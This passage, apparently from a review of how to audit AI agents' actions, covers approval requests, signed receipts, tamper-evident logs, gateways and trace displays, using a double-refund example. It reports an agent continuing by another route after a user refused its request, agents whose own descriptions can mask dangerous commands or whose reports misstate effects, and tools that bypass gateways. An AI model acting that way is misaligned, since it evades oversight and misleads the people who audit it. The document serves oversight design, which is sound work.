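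| 4 | As at level 3, and the approval also refers to that fingerprint |

Azarang chose 15 of the repositories because they used tools for attestations, which are signed statements about how a file was built. All 15 declared level 3. The published evidence confirmed this for five and showed a lower level for two. The other eight may also meet level 3, but he could not determine their level, mostly because the release page had only source code and no built files to check. He classified some of these as undetermined under a rule he added after the grading.

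None of the 30 repositories declared level 4. A reader could at best confirm that a particular file had passed its checks, but could not link it to a person's approval. A general permission to pay invoices has the same weakness, because the record shows that someone gave approval but not what they approved.

### How people answer approval requests

Even a record with every element in place may come from someone who barely looked at the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents working on files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, or 36%. In 80 cases, the user had switched on a mode that allows every action without asking. In 31, the request didn't tell the user enough to judge it. (The two figures add up to 111, so some reports involved both problems.)

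Users accepted the risk of automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. If the harness logs each action in such a session as approved, an auditor should treat those entries as evidence of a single decision to turn on automatic approval. The study can't show how often approval fails, because it starts from reports of trouble and leaves out sessions where nothing went wrong.

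A high approval rate wouldn't show whether people review requests carefully either. Suppose that 97 of 100 requests are harmless. A perfect reviewer would approve those 97, and someone who always clicks "yes" would approve all 100, including the three harmful ones, so their approval rates would be similar. To distinguish the two reviewers, researchers would have to plant harmful requests and count how many of those requests people refuse.

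*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore turn a tired user's clicks into permanent permissions for the agent.

What people see before they click also varies between products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared the requests in May 2026:

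| What the request shows | Examples |
|---|---|
| A bare question about whether to allow the action | ChatGPT Actions, Manus by default |
| The raw command or tool call | Claude Code by default |
| The command and an explanation of the risk | Gemini CLI when it asks for wider permissions, Microsoft Agent Framework |
| A summary, with more detail on demand | Cursor's administrator view, GitHub Copilot's agent mode |

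When an agent asks for approval by showing a raw command, the command is more useful to a programmer than to an accountant, but sometimes neither can tell what it will do. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, lets the agent run whatever the script contains, even though the request looks routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* argues that requests should tell users what will happen to their files, which the command often doesn't show.

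The agent's own explanation can become part of the approval record. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the model writes the description in the approval request, so a reassuring reason can accompany a dangerous command. It recommends that the harness display its own warning first. If the approver relied on the agent's account, the approval adds little independent support when a firm uses it to check that account.

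Harnesses can also create misleading records when nobody answers an approval request. If the harness refuses a request because it timed out, the log may show a refusal that no person made. Four of the five harnesses tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* wait indefinitely, which avoids this but can stall the task. If a user stops the run, the harness should withdraw any open requests so that a later click has no effect, and tell the model that nobody refused them.

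Refusing a request may not stop the agent. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent then carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. An auditor who finds a refused request should therefore check whether the agent later achieved the same result with a different command.

### Approving each action or a batch

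Asking a person to approve every action gives the auditor a separate decision to compare with each payment, but the long series of requests tires people out. With batch approval, the person makes one decision about a defined set of actions, and software blocks anything outside it. Walsh might spend ten minutes on a list of 40 invoices, each with a supplier, a bank account and an amount. He or she would probably pay more attention to that list than to 40 pop-ups spread over an afternoon, although this is a judgement rather than a measured result.

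Approving actions in batches works only if the limits are precise. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that options such as "always allow" reduce fatigue but widen what the agent can do without review. Permission to email anyone for the rest of the session also covers many actions with one approval, but it is close to no approval. An auditor should be able to check whether each action falls within an approved batch by comparing fields, as with Zhao's grants.

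A limit on each action doesn't necessarily limit the total. With a £5,000 limit per payment, an agent could make ten payments of £4,800 and spend £48,000 without breaking the rule. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting the combined effect of actions as one of the main unresolved problems in authorising agents. A firm can set a total for a batch of payments and have the payment system enforce it. Setting a total for information is much harder, because ten emails that each look harmless may together reveal a client's identity.

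Batch approval also cannot catch a harmful action that fits the permission. If a fraudster has changed the bank details on one of Walsh's 40 invoices before the agent draws up the list, the software will accept the payment because it matches the list. Reviewing each action may not catch it either, unless Walsh checks the bank details against another source.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes combining the two methods. A person would sign a mandate with a defined scope and separately approve particular actions, and the records would link each action to the person who authorised it. It probably makes sense to approve repetitive actions in batches when their important details fit into a list, and to request separate approval for actions that are irreversible or depend on judgement, such as sending a confidential report to a new recipient.

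Another approach is to let software decide which actions need a person's approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found no product in May 2026 that adapted its approval requests to the risk of each action. *Let the Agent Do It?* reported that by October, permission systems were increasingly using the user's instructions to decide whether to allow an action. When a program allows an action, the log should identify that program so that nobody later mistakes its decision for a person's.

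### What the approver understood

An approval record can at best show what the person saw and how they answered, and some systems record less than that. *I-HITL* (2026) describes a product from World that requires a cryptographic proof from a person before an agent can act. The person's app shows a description written by the agent, but the proof isn't tied to that description. An auditor could therefore confirm that the person approved something, but not what the app had shown them.

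*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes tying the approval to the action's exact effect and showing that effect on a display the agent does not control. European rules already require something similar for electronic payments that need strong authentication. The bank has to show the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code is valid only for those details. With such a record, the firm could show that Walsh saw "£4,800 to Harlow Ltd" before approving it, but not that Walsh knew what the invoice was for or had any reason to think it was genuine.

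Zhao notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to understand a system's limitations and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A list of approvals could not show that overseers meet this requirement, but training records and tests with planted errors could provide some evidence of it.

A firm can record what text was on the screen, how long the request stayed open and whether the approver opened the attachment. These records are better evidence of a careless approval than of a careful one. An approver who accepted a 40-page contract after two seconds without opening it almost certainly hadn't read it for that approval. If the contract was open for an hour, the approver may have read every page or been away from the desk.

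## Prototype systems for signed receipts and records of effects

An approval record may show that Walsh allowed a payment to Harlow Ltd, but not that the payment went out, or that it went out only once. To check that, an auditor needs a record made when the action happens and evidence of what the action changed. Several prototype systems produce such records. They use much the same cryptography and differ mainly in who runs the software that writes and signs the record. The developers tested their own systems, mostly on small or synthetic workloads.

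### Recorders on the agent's side

Brian Kuan's halo-record is a free Python package that runs inside the agent. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, it adds one line to a hash-chained file for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. A customer can check the file without a key or the vendor's permission. But the vendor could delete a day's records and recompute the remaining hashes, as with any chain that one party holds alone.

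Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, deal with agents that cite sources. An agent's answer may contain a genuine citation, and its log may be accurate, yet the citation may belong to another claim or another run. Their harness therefore ties the pieces together:

1. It records the run's events in order, up to and including the answer, and hashes the sequence.
2. It notes exactly where the claim appears in the answer and hashes its wording.
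3. It records the cited passage, its position and the version of the document.
4. It computes one hash over all of this.

A program checks the result by rereading the answer and the source and recomputing the hashes. In tests, the researchers swapped pieces between claims, runs and document versions, and the program detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. When they moved a claim from one answer to another, a citation plus a separate log exposed the swap only 18% of the time, compared with 99% for the joint record.

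The program does not establish that the passage supports the claim. A separate rule tests this by word overlap, and it accepted all 16 claims that the researchers had written to fool it. The rule requires the source to contain at least half of the claim's distinct words. It would therefore accept "The committee approved the merger" based on "The committee did not approve the merger", which contains three of the claim's four distinct words. A stricter rule still had a false-acceptance rate of 7.3% on 384 pairs of claims and passages. The design also assumes an honest harness, so it does not protect against a harness that records false events.

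*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that sits in the path of the agent's tool calls but is still under the operator's control. It stores the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also stores the agent's sources, the software versions and the source of any delegated authority. It omits reasoning text, partly because model providers may forbid customers from logging it.

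Their threat model is an attacker who takes over the agent's computer and then edits, deletes or reorders earlier entries, or shows different histories to different people. Nothing the recorder writes after the takeover can be trusted, and the design doesn't guarantee that every action reaches the recorder. The researchers tampered with ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed the last entry, because no later entry existed to reveal the change. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports the same weakness in its own signed log, which had no record of how long the chain should be. When the researchers added a fingerprint for every batch of 100 events, they detected the tampering at all ten positions. To detect two conflicting histories, they also had to publish the fingerprints on a blockchain.

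The separate fields also made the log easier to search. A text search for policy checks in a plain log returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. A search of the structured log returned only the relevant entry.

### Gateways in front of the tools

A gateway checks each tool call before it runs. If the gateway has its own machine and key, the agent's harness cannot rewrite the gateway's records, although the same firm may run both.

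Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a gateway of this kind. It allows a call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and signs an entry containing the tool's name, the full arguments, the output and the decision. Nian and colleagues, who include two of its developers, report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, with 99% of calls delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). An attacker who knows the rules might still get past it. The entries identify the program that made the call, but not the whole chain of delegation behind it.

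Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, assumes an attacker who can put any text in front of the model, including a false claim to be the owner. The gateway therefore ignores what the text claims about identity:

1. The user's software authenticates each message with a secret key that it shares with the gateway, and adds the time and a single-use number to prevent replays.
2. The gateway verifies the message and issues a receipt in the form of a QR code.
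3. When the agent calls a tool, it must cite the latest verified message. The gateway checks that user's permissions and logs its decision.

The code in Kodathala's receipt covers only the user's identifier, the message's identifier and a hash of the message. Strictly, it proves that the gateway accepted that message, although Kodathala presents the receipt as proof that a particular person authorised a particular action. An auditor needs the gateway's log to connect the message with a tool call. By default the gateway only returns a verdict and leaves the harness to run the tool, so even an "allow" entry doesn't prove that the tool ran.

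People tend to forward receipts as screenshots, so Kodathala tested eight ways of handling the image, including compression, cropping and screenshots. On average, 94% of the QR codes still verified, whereas an ordinary signature over the image file failed after any re-encoding. The check rejected all 25 forgeries made with the wrong key. That is a small sample, but guessing a 128-bit code is impractical anyway. The main weakness is that the same key creates and checks the code, so anyone who can verify a receipt can also forge one. In a dispute, a customer would have to trust the firm's own gateway to verify the receipt.

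A gateway also doesn't record calls that bypass it. In trials with two agent products, Kodathala left their built-in shell, file and web tools on, and the model used those to carry out the sensitive action. A firm can prevent this by blocking all network access from the agent's machine except to the gateway. It can also keep the passwords on the gateway, so that tools that bypass the gateway can't use them.

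### Receipts from the tool or the receiving system

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, assumes that an attacker controls both the agent and its operator's systems, so nothing from that side can count as proof. In the proposed protocol, Sello, the service that receives the call signs the receipt:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token. The token contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, and the token's issuer has signed it, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
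2. The service verifies the token and performs or refuses the request.
3. It writes a receipt with the time, a hash of the request, a hash of the reply, and a status of success, error or denied.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public log.
5. The owner finds the receipts by a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

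An agent that never sent an email cannot produce the mail service's receipt for it, even if it reports the email as sent. The protocol fails if the service colludes with the operator or someone steals the service's signing key. It also produces no receipt when the agent acts without calling a participating service, so an empty list of receipts doesn't show whether the agent was idle or worked elsewhere. A more immediate problem is that services have no reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero, and suggests that regulation, or payment systems that settle only with a receipt, could change that.

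Figuera compares seven other systems and credits none of them with receiver signing. Signet comes close, because its tool server holds its own key and signs its responses. Whether such a signature is independent depends on who runs the server. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, distinguish a tool, which runs alongside the agent or can be called directly by it, from a service, which the agent reaches over a network. They want both to record the request they receive, not the agent's description of it. But an operator who runs the tool can also use its key, so the tool's signature is no more independent than one from the operator's own gateway.

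### A refund that happened twice

A receipt for a call shows that a system received a request and how it responded, but it may not show what changed. Suppose a shop's agent is allowed to refund a customer up to €50 in total. It requests a refund of €40, and the payment service sends the money, but the service's reply gets lost. After 30 seconds the harness treats the call as failed and repeats it. The service sends another €40, and this time the reply arrives. The agent reports that it has refunded the customer €40, although the service has sent €80.

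| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Agent's final report | One refund of €40 |
| Harness log | Two calls, one timeout and one success |
| Gateway log | Two allowed requests, each below €50 |
| Receipts from the payment service | Two successful requests |
| Payment ledger | Two refunds of €40, so €80 in total |

The shop has paid out €30 more than the grant allowed. The report matches the only success message the agent received. If the harness repeated the call automatically, the model may have no record that there were two calls.

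The harness log includes both calls, but a timeout doesn't show whether the service had already acted. *Agent Flight Recorder* has an effects field that can hold the tool's return value, a comparison of the state before and after the call, or an error. If the recorder had only data from the harness, it would enter an error for the first call.

A gateway that checks each request separately allows both requests. One that adds up the amounts it has allowed would reach €80 and refuse the retry. But it would also refuse the retry if the first attempt had failed, leaving the customer without a refund. The gateway cannot determine whether the first attempt failed without querying the payment service.

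Under Sello, the service would publish two receipts even though one reply never arrived. The receipts include the amounts only inside a hash, so the auditor would also need a copy of the request. To stop a service from passing off an old event as a new one, Sello counts receipts as a single event if they match in service key, token, action, request, reply and time to the nearest second. Two real refunds within the same second would therefore count as one if the replies were identical. The 30-second gap prevents that here, and a unique refund number in each reply would too.

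One way the shop can establish the effect is to compare the state before and after the run. If the balance was €1,000 before and €920 after, it fell by €80. But if a colleague refunded another customer €15 in the meantime, the balance would fall by €95, and the shop could not tell from the balance alone how much of that the agent caused.

Another way is a read-back, where a program separate from the agent queries the payment service after the run. It should request every refund on the order, because a query about only the refund the agent reported would return "successful" and miss the other. The program may have to repeat the query later, because a pending refund might not appear yet.

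The payment service's ledger is the best evidence if each entry has an amount, a time and an identifier that links it to one of the agent's calls. The shop can check the ledger against a bank statement. Payment services already keep ledgers, so the shop doesn't have to wait for them to adopt a receipt protocol. If the service uses unique keys to recognise repeated requests, the shop could also prevent the double refund by sending the same key with both attempts.

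### Witnesses and transparency logs

If the shop later deletes one of the refunds from its log and recomputes the chain, an outside witness can expose the deletion. In halo-record, the witness periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. If it stored a count of 412 and the shop now presents 411 records for the same period, a record is missing. The shop could still delete a new entry before the witness next stores the count. Help Net Security also points out that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the customer.

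A transparency log is a public list to which anyone with permission can add entries but from which nobody can remove them unnoticed. It usually arranges its hashes in a *Merkle tree*, which combines entries in pairs. With the toy rule used for hash chains (three times the first number plus the second, keeping the last two digits), four receipts with the values 12, 40, 25 and 31 combine as follows:

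- 12 and 40: 3 × 12 + 40 = 76
- 25 and 31: 3 × 25 + 31 = 106, which leaves 06
- 76 and 06: 3 × 76 + 6 = 234, which leaves 34

The log publishes the final value, 34, called the root. To prove that it contains the receipt 25, it supplies only 31 and 76. From these and the receipt, the auditor computes 06 and then 34, and checks that against the published root. For a million receipts, such a proof needs about 20 hashes. Independent witnesses also sign each root, so the log's operator can't easily show one history to the shop and another to the customer.

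A log can leave out receipts even if every receipt it returns to the auditor has a valid proof. Figuera gives the example of a log that holds twenty matching receipts and returns ten, all of which pass every check. The first version of Sello does not guarantee a complete answer. To address this, the log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the owner could download the whole log, or services could publish each receipt in several logs.

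Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their fingerprints on a blockchain instead. They consider this worthwhile mainly when two organisations have not agreed in advance on a log or timestamping service they both trust. For a firm's internal audits, they think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. Even with a blockchain, an auditor needs the operator to hand over the entries, because the public fingerprints do not reveal them.

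Kuehlewind and Birkholz combine these parts in a draft for the IETF. The user's software, the agent and the service each record their own side of an interaction, and a shared identifier links the records. The draft proposes four types of record: interactions (such as prompts and approvals), actions, delegations, and changes in authorisation (such as a new grant or a revocation). A separate auditing service collects and signs the records.

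The draft also distinguishes attestation, which provides evidence about the software and configuration that produced a record, from registration in a transparency log, which establishes that the record existed with the same content when someone registered it. For the refund, attestation could show that unmodified software wrote the harness log, and registration could show that nobody changed the log afterwards. Neither would correct the log entry, which records "timeout" for a payment that went through.

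The draft allows an agent's host to act as its own recorder if it registers its records in a transparency log. This seems too permissive, because the log would preserve false entries too. The document is an individual proposal from May 2026, not a standard, and this version expires on 19 November 2026.

### Time, storage and keys

| Source | What the developers timed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Recording one event | 0.048 ms, against 0.020 ms for plain logging |
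| Kodathala | One policy decision | At most 0.03 ms |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All checks on a request with one tool call | 0.17 ms |
| Hu and colleagues | Writing a record, then verifying it | 0.19 ms, then 0.47 ms |
| Figuera | Creating a receipt, then verifying it | 0.45 ms, then 0.28 ms |
| Nian and colleagues, on Aegis | The whole detour through the gateway | 8.3 ms |

These figures can't be used to rank the designs, because the Aegis time includes a network round trip and Figuera used a mock log on the same computer. A model call usually takes seconds, so none of these delays would be noticeable. The records also take up little space. *Agent Flight Recorder* needs 512 bytes per event, or about 5 megabytes a day for an agent that takes 10,000 actions. A Sello receipt takes 467 bytes regardless of the size of the request, since it contains only hashes. The firm still has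 to store the original emails and files if it wants to show anyone what they contained.

The cost of using a blockchain depends on which one the firm chooses and how often it publishes. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. With batches of that size and one event per second, an attacker could rewrite up to the last 100 seconds unnoticed. Batches of ten shorten that to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

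Managing the keys is likely to take more effort. A thief who has a service's signing key can forge its receipts until the service revokes the key, and can also backdate them. Sello therefore uses the time when the log accepted a receipt, which the thief cannot backdate. Receipts logged between the theft and the revocation remain doubtful. If the owner loses the decryption key, all past receipts become unreadable.

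### Sensitive content and deletion

An audit log of an agent that handles email can become a second copy of the mail. halo-record avoids storing raw arguments by keeping a hash and a redacted summary. But the redaction matches common patterns of passwords and personal data, so it could miss a sentence about someone's illness. Hashing also doesn't hide short values well. If a log contained a plain hash of the refund amount alone, anyone could hash all 5,000 amounts from €0.01 to €50.00 and find the match. Sello encrypts the contents, but the public part of each receipt still reveals which service signed it and which receipts belong to the same token.

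Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, which is a problem when a customer has the right to have their data erased. The usual solution is to encrypt the content, compute the chain over hashes, and later make the content unreadable without changing the chain. Kodathala's gateway clears the encrypted content of old entries and logs the deletion. It keeps the entries' hashes and decisions, so the chain still verifies. But old backups would remain readable as long as the gateway has its master key.

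Destroying the key also makes the backups unreadable, but only if nobody can recreate it. *Agent Flight Recorder* derives a key for each batch of events from a master secret, then derives a key for each event from the batch key. This lets an operator give an auditor the keys to some events without revealing the rest. But the operator can also use the batch key to recompute an event key that has been destroyed, so Bindschaedler and colleagues require the operator to destroy or replace the batch key. By the same reasoning, someone with the master secret could regenerate the batch key, so the operator would also have to destroy the master secret or generate the batch keys independently. Before removing a batch key, the operator would need to re-encrypt the other events in the batch to avoid losing them.

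Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies European data protection law. Compliance may depend on whether the remaining metadata still identifies someone. The erasure also destroys evidence. Afterward, a firm could prove that its gateway allowed an email at 14:10, but not what the email disclosed. Before destroying the keys, the firm has to decide how long disputes are likely to keep arising, and legal retention periods may set a minimum time for keeping the keys.

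### Recovering authorship when the logs are missing

Sometimes only the agents' finished text survives, for instance when several agents write a report together and someone pastes it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tests whether an auditor can then work out which agent wrote which part. While each agent writes, the system slightly shifts the agent's word choices according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later look for these statistical traces. The method cannot help unless the firm switched it on before the agents wrote the text.

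Nian and colleagues, whose group developed this method, report that it assigned 82–87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent in groups of four to six. When they removed all the agents' identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to 22–24%, compared with 0–4% for other methods. If that score measures how often the method named the right agent, it is poor, since random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time. The researchers tested the method on text with names removed, boundaries shuffled and passages redacted, but not against an attacker who deliberately targets the hidden signal.

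Nian and colleagues also explain that no recovery method can restore a detail that nobody recorded and that left no trace in the surviving material. Signing an old log protects it from then on but does not show that it was unaltered before it was signed. In the refund case, this kind of analysis might identify the agent that wrote "I refunded €40", but the shop would still need the payment ledger to discover the other €40.

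## Studies of what users, developers and auditors need from a trace

Once the shop has the payment ledger, several people will have questions about the €40 refund that went out twice. The employee who gave the agent the task wants to know how much money is gone and how to get it back. An engineer wants to know why the harness repeated the call. An auditor has to compare the payments with the grant, and the customer may want to know whether the shop will ask for money back.

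Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that one trace rarely serves all these readers without translation. They divide the needs roughly like this:

| Reader | What they need |
|---|---|
| User | The actions that had consequences, the current state, and what they can still change |
| Developer | The detailed steps, the errors and the state of the environment |
| Auditor | The permissions, the policy versions, the origin of each record, and any overrides |
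| Affected outsider | The action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation, and a route to correction |

Shi and DiFranzo also include operators, who need current warnings while the agent is running. A full trace could expose private data to people who don't need it, while a short summary could leave out the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. They therefore recommend separate views that share an identifier for each action.

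Shi and DiFranzo's evidence comes from 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described traces or monitoring, but only two clearly described how to repair an action's effects, and one described how a person could challenge an action. One coder did most of the classification, and the firms may have unpublished procedures. Shi and DiFranzo did not interview any readers, so their division of needs is only an argument.

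*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking agents' work rather than reviewing it in full. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), four practitioners who had to act on audits of generative AI wanted more than a summary of the failures. They also wanted to know what the audit had covered, how the auditors had produced each finding, and whether a successful attack would still work after a fix. Nian and colleagues found that developers' monitoring tools do not address who was responsible for an action or whether anyone has changed the record, so auditors cannot rely on those tools alone.

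### How well people find errors

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at once. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect recipes, and ten of twelve to compare the cost of annual passes and day tickets for an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. One participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained two.

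The second study replaced the long display with three kinds of summary, although participants could still open the full trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, and a cited summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct.

| Display | Correct judgements, all answers | Correct judgements, wrong answers only | Average time | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
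|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 57% | 39% | 391 s | 2.75 |
| Cited summary | 63% | 52% | 390 s | 2.17 |
| Specification | 77% | 65% | 525 s | 2.08 |
| Original display | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 3.00 |

Participants did different tasks with each design, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent carried out a step badly.

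Participants liked the original display least. But eight of them also ranked the designs by how well they supported checking, and on average they put the original first because of its detail.

In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the original display and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The improvement came from right answers, of which they rejected two with the original display and none with the new one.

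The new display seemed to save time. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with it and 271 seconds without it. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. With so few participants, the size of both effects is uncertain, and the time saving could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence, because they had marked requirements as met whenever the agent's trace listed them as met, even if this was false.

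### Looking things up and judging the result

Two other experiments found larger gains in accuracy from better displays. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered questions about an agent's activity, its commands, the files it produced and its errors. They got 93% right with the new interface and 80% with the agent's own dashboard. With the new interface, they were also 74 seconds faster on questions about files and 59 seconds faster on questions about how long each part of the run took. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a display called VibeTrace on ten traces from real coding sessions. Participants answered 95% of questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the coding agent's native logs.

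These experiments mostly asked about events in the trace, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked whether the agent's answer was correct. To judge that, a reader may need to know about a web page that the agent never opened. A display can't supply information missing from the trace, so a developer looking for a failed step may benefit more from a better display than a user checking the result.

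In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of AI agents reviewed finished runs that contained errors in either the prompt or the agent's work. A program called Trace2Flow turned the trace into a diagram of connected steps. Participants understood the runs better and found more errors with the diagram than with only the prompt. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence, so a diagram probably works best as a guide to the records.

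On follow-up tasks, participants could edit the diagram or adapt the earlier prompt. The two methods did not differ significantly in success, time or difficulty, but people with experience of workflow software tended to prefer the diagram. Their preference does not show how well they detect errors.

Participants' confidence was also misleading in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 36 people used an agent to write short Python programs, some with a planted defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The researchers had warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

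Time spent was a better sign of whether participants would resolve the defect. They took an average of 10.8 minutes when they resolved it and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, although finding and fixing a defect itself takes time. Experienced programmers did better, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects on the task immediately after a failed test, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A general reminder to check the agent's work may also wear off by the next task, so if a program has found that the agent reported €40 and the ledger shows €80, the employee should see that discrepancy at the top of the page.

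### Explanations written from the trace

An explanation doesn't have to come from the agent that acted. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, built a separate pipeline that writes one from the log:

1. A program converts the trace into standard steps. It separates text that the agent wrote from results that its tools returned.
2. A language model divides the user's goal into requirements that someone could check one by one.
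3. At each step, the model judges from the agent's next action whether the agent treated a requirement as settled. It also looks for evidence that the requirement was met, and has to point to the relevant entries.
4. A program discards pointers to missing entries or entries of the wrong kind, then labels each requirement.
5. A language model turns the resulting report into prose. Its instructions forbid it to add anything from outside the report.

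The label depends on whether the agent treated the requirement as settled, whether its own text supported that, and whether a tool's result supported it. These three yes-or-no answers give eight combinations. For example, if the agent treated the requirement as settled without any evidence, the label is "Ungrounded".

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions. For 32 of these, a person wrote a reference report in the same format. On average, the pipeline's reports matched 81.6% of the requirements in the reference, while reports that the same model wrote in one go matched 6.1%. Under the strict scoring, one wrong status or piece of supporting evidence made the whole entry an error. The reference also used the pipeline's own categories, so the gap may be smaller under another standard.

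When the model wrote narratives directly from the trace, human raters found 73% of them reasonably complete but judged 46% unfaithful to the trace. They rated 31% positively overall, compared with 97% of the pipeline's narratives. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) likewise reports that structured explanations outperformed those from general-purpose models.

A model that judged the narratives was much more lenient than the human raters. Among the narratives both rated, the model gave a positive overall score to 83% of the directly written ones, while humans gave one to 22%. But when the model could compare the narratives with the pipeline's structured report, it flagged 14 of the 16 that humans had found unfaithful. Based on the published percentages, it also flagged about 20 of the 70 that humans had accepted. A firm could use such a model to select narratives for human review, but not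 to approve them.

The raters scored the text, but nobody tested whether reading it helped users understand the runs better. The method also shows which evidence the agent had when it acted, which may not be what caused the action. Even a faithful explanation can mislead if the trace is incomplete. In the refund case, the method would label the requirement "refund the customer €40" as "Externally Grounded" because of the success message, although the customer received €80.

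### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose a standard bundle of evidence for each finished run, which they call the Minimal Explanation Packet. It has four named parts:

- a summary of the plan
- traces of the tools' inputs and outputs
- hashes of the evidence
- changes or differences relating to policy and fairness

For the refund, the packet could contain the agent's plan, both calls, a hash of the payment ledger and a note that the total exceeded the €50 limit. A measure of fairness would need data from many refunds, because it compares how the system treats different groups.

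The packet would save an auditor from collecting these items separately. But none of the four items, as named, explicitly includes a grant or an effect record, so an organization that adopted the packet should add both. Raza and colleagues proposed the packet but did not build it or test it with readers. They also list five groups of readers, from end users to affected third parties, who would still need different presentations of the same packet.

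### One refund record, four projections

A projection is a rule that turns a trace into a view for a particular reader. It selects entries, redacts details the reader should not see, and determines how the rest is worded. Each statement in the view includes the identifiers of the entries it is based on, so a reader with permission can look them up.

The combined record of the refund might look like this:

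| Identifier | Entry | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| g1 | Permission to refund this customer up to €50 in total | Authorisation server |
| h1 | Call for a €40 refund, timeout after 30 seconds | Harness |
| h2 | Same call again, success | Harness |
| w1, w2 | Two allowed requests | Gateway |
| r1, r2 | Receipts for two successful requests | Payment service |
| p1, p2 | Two ledger entries, each a refund of €40 | Payment service |
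| a1 | Final report of one €40 refund | Model |

Four projections of it could keep and drop the following:

| Reader | Keeps | Drops | First line of the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | g1, p1, p2, a1, and ways to recover the money | Calls, gateway decisions, receipts | "The customer received €80, which is €30 over the limit (g1, p1, p2)." |
| Developer | h1, h2, w1, w2, p1, p2, with times and error codes | Customer's name and bank details | "The harness repeated a call after a timeout, and both refunds went out (h1, h2, p1, p2)." |
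| Auditor | Every entry, with its writer, signature and policy version | Customer's name, replaced by a code | "Two refunds totalling €80 exceeded a grant of €50 (g1, p1, p2)." |
| Customer | p1, p2, bank references, the reason for the refund, and a contact | Instructions to the agent, software details, internal logs | "We sent you two refunds of €40 (p1, p2)." |

The employee's view should also show that running the task again could send a third refund. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish retrying a task from repairing its effects, and here a retry caused the second refund. The shop has to ask the payment service or the customer to return the money, because deleting an entry doesn't undo the payment.

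All four views include p1 and p2, so the readers can discuss the same two payments. If the customer quotes p2 in a complaint, the auditor can find that payment and the records linked to it without showing the customer the whole trace.

### Where a projection can go wrong

Suppose a model writes the employee's view and omits entry p1, so the view reads "The customer received a €40 refund (p2)". The sentence is true and its citation is correct, so checking it against its source would not reveal the omission.

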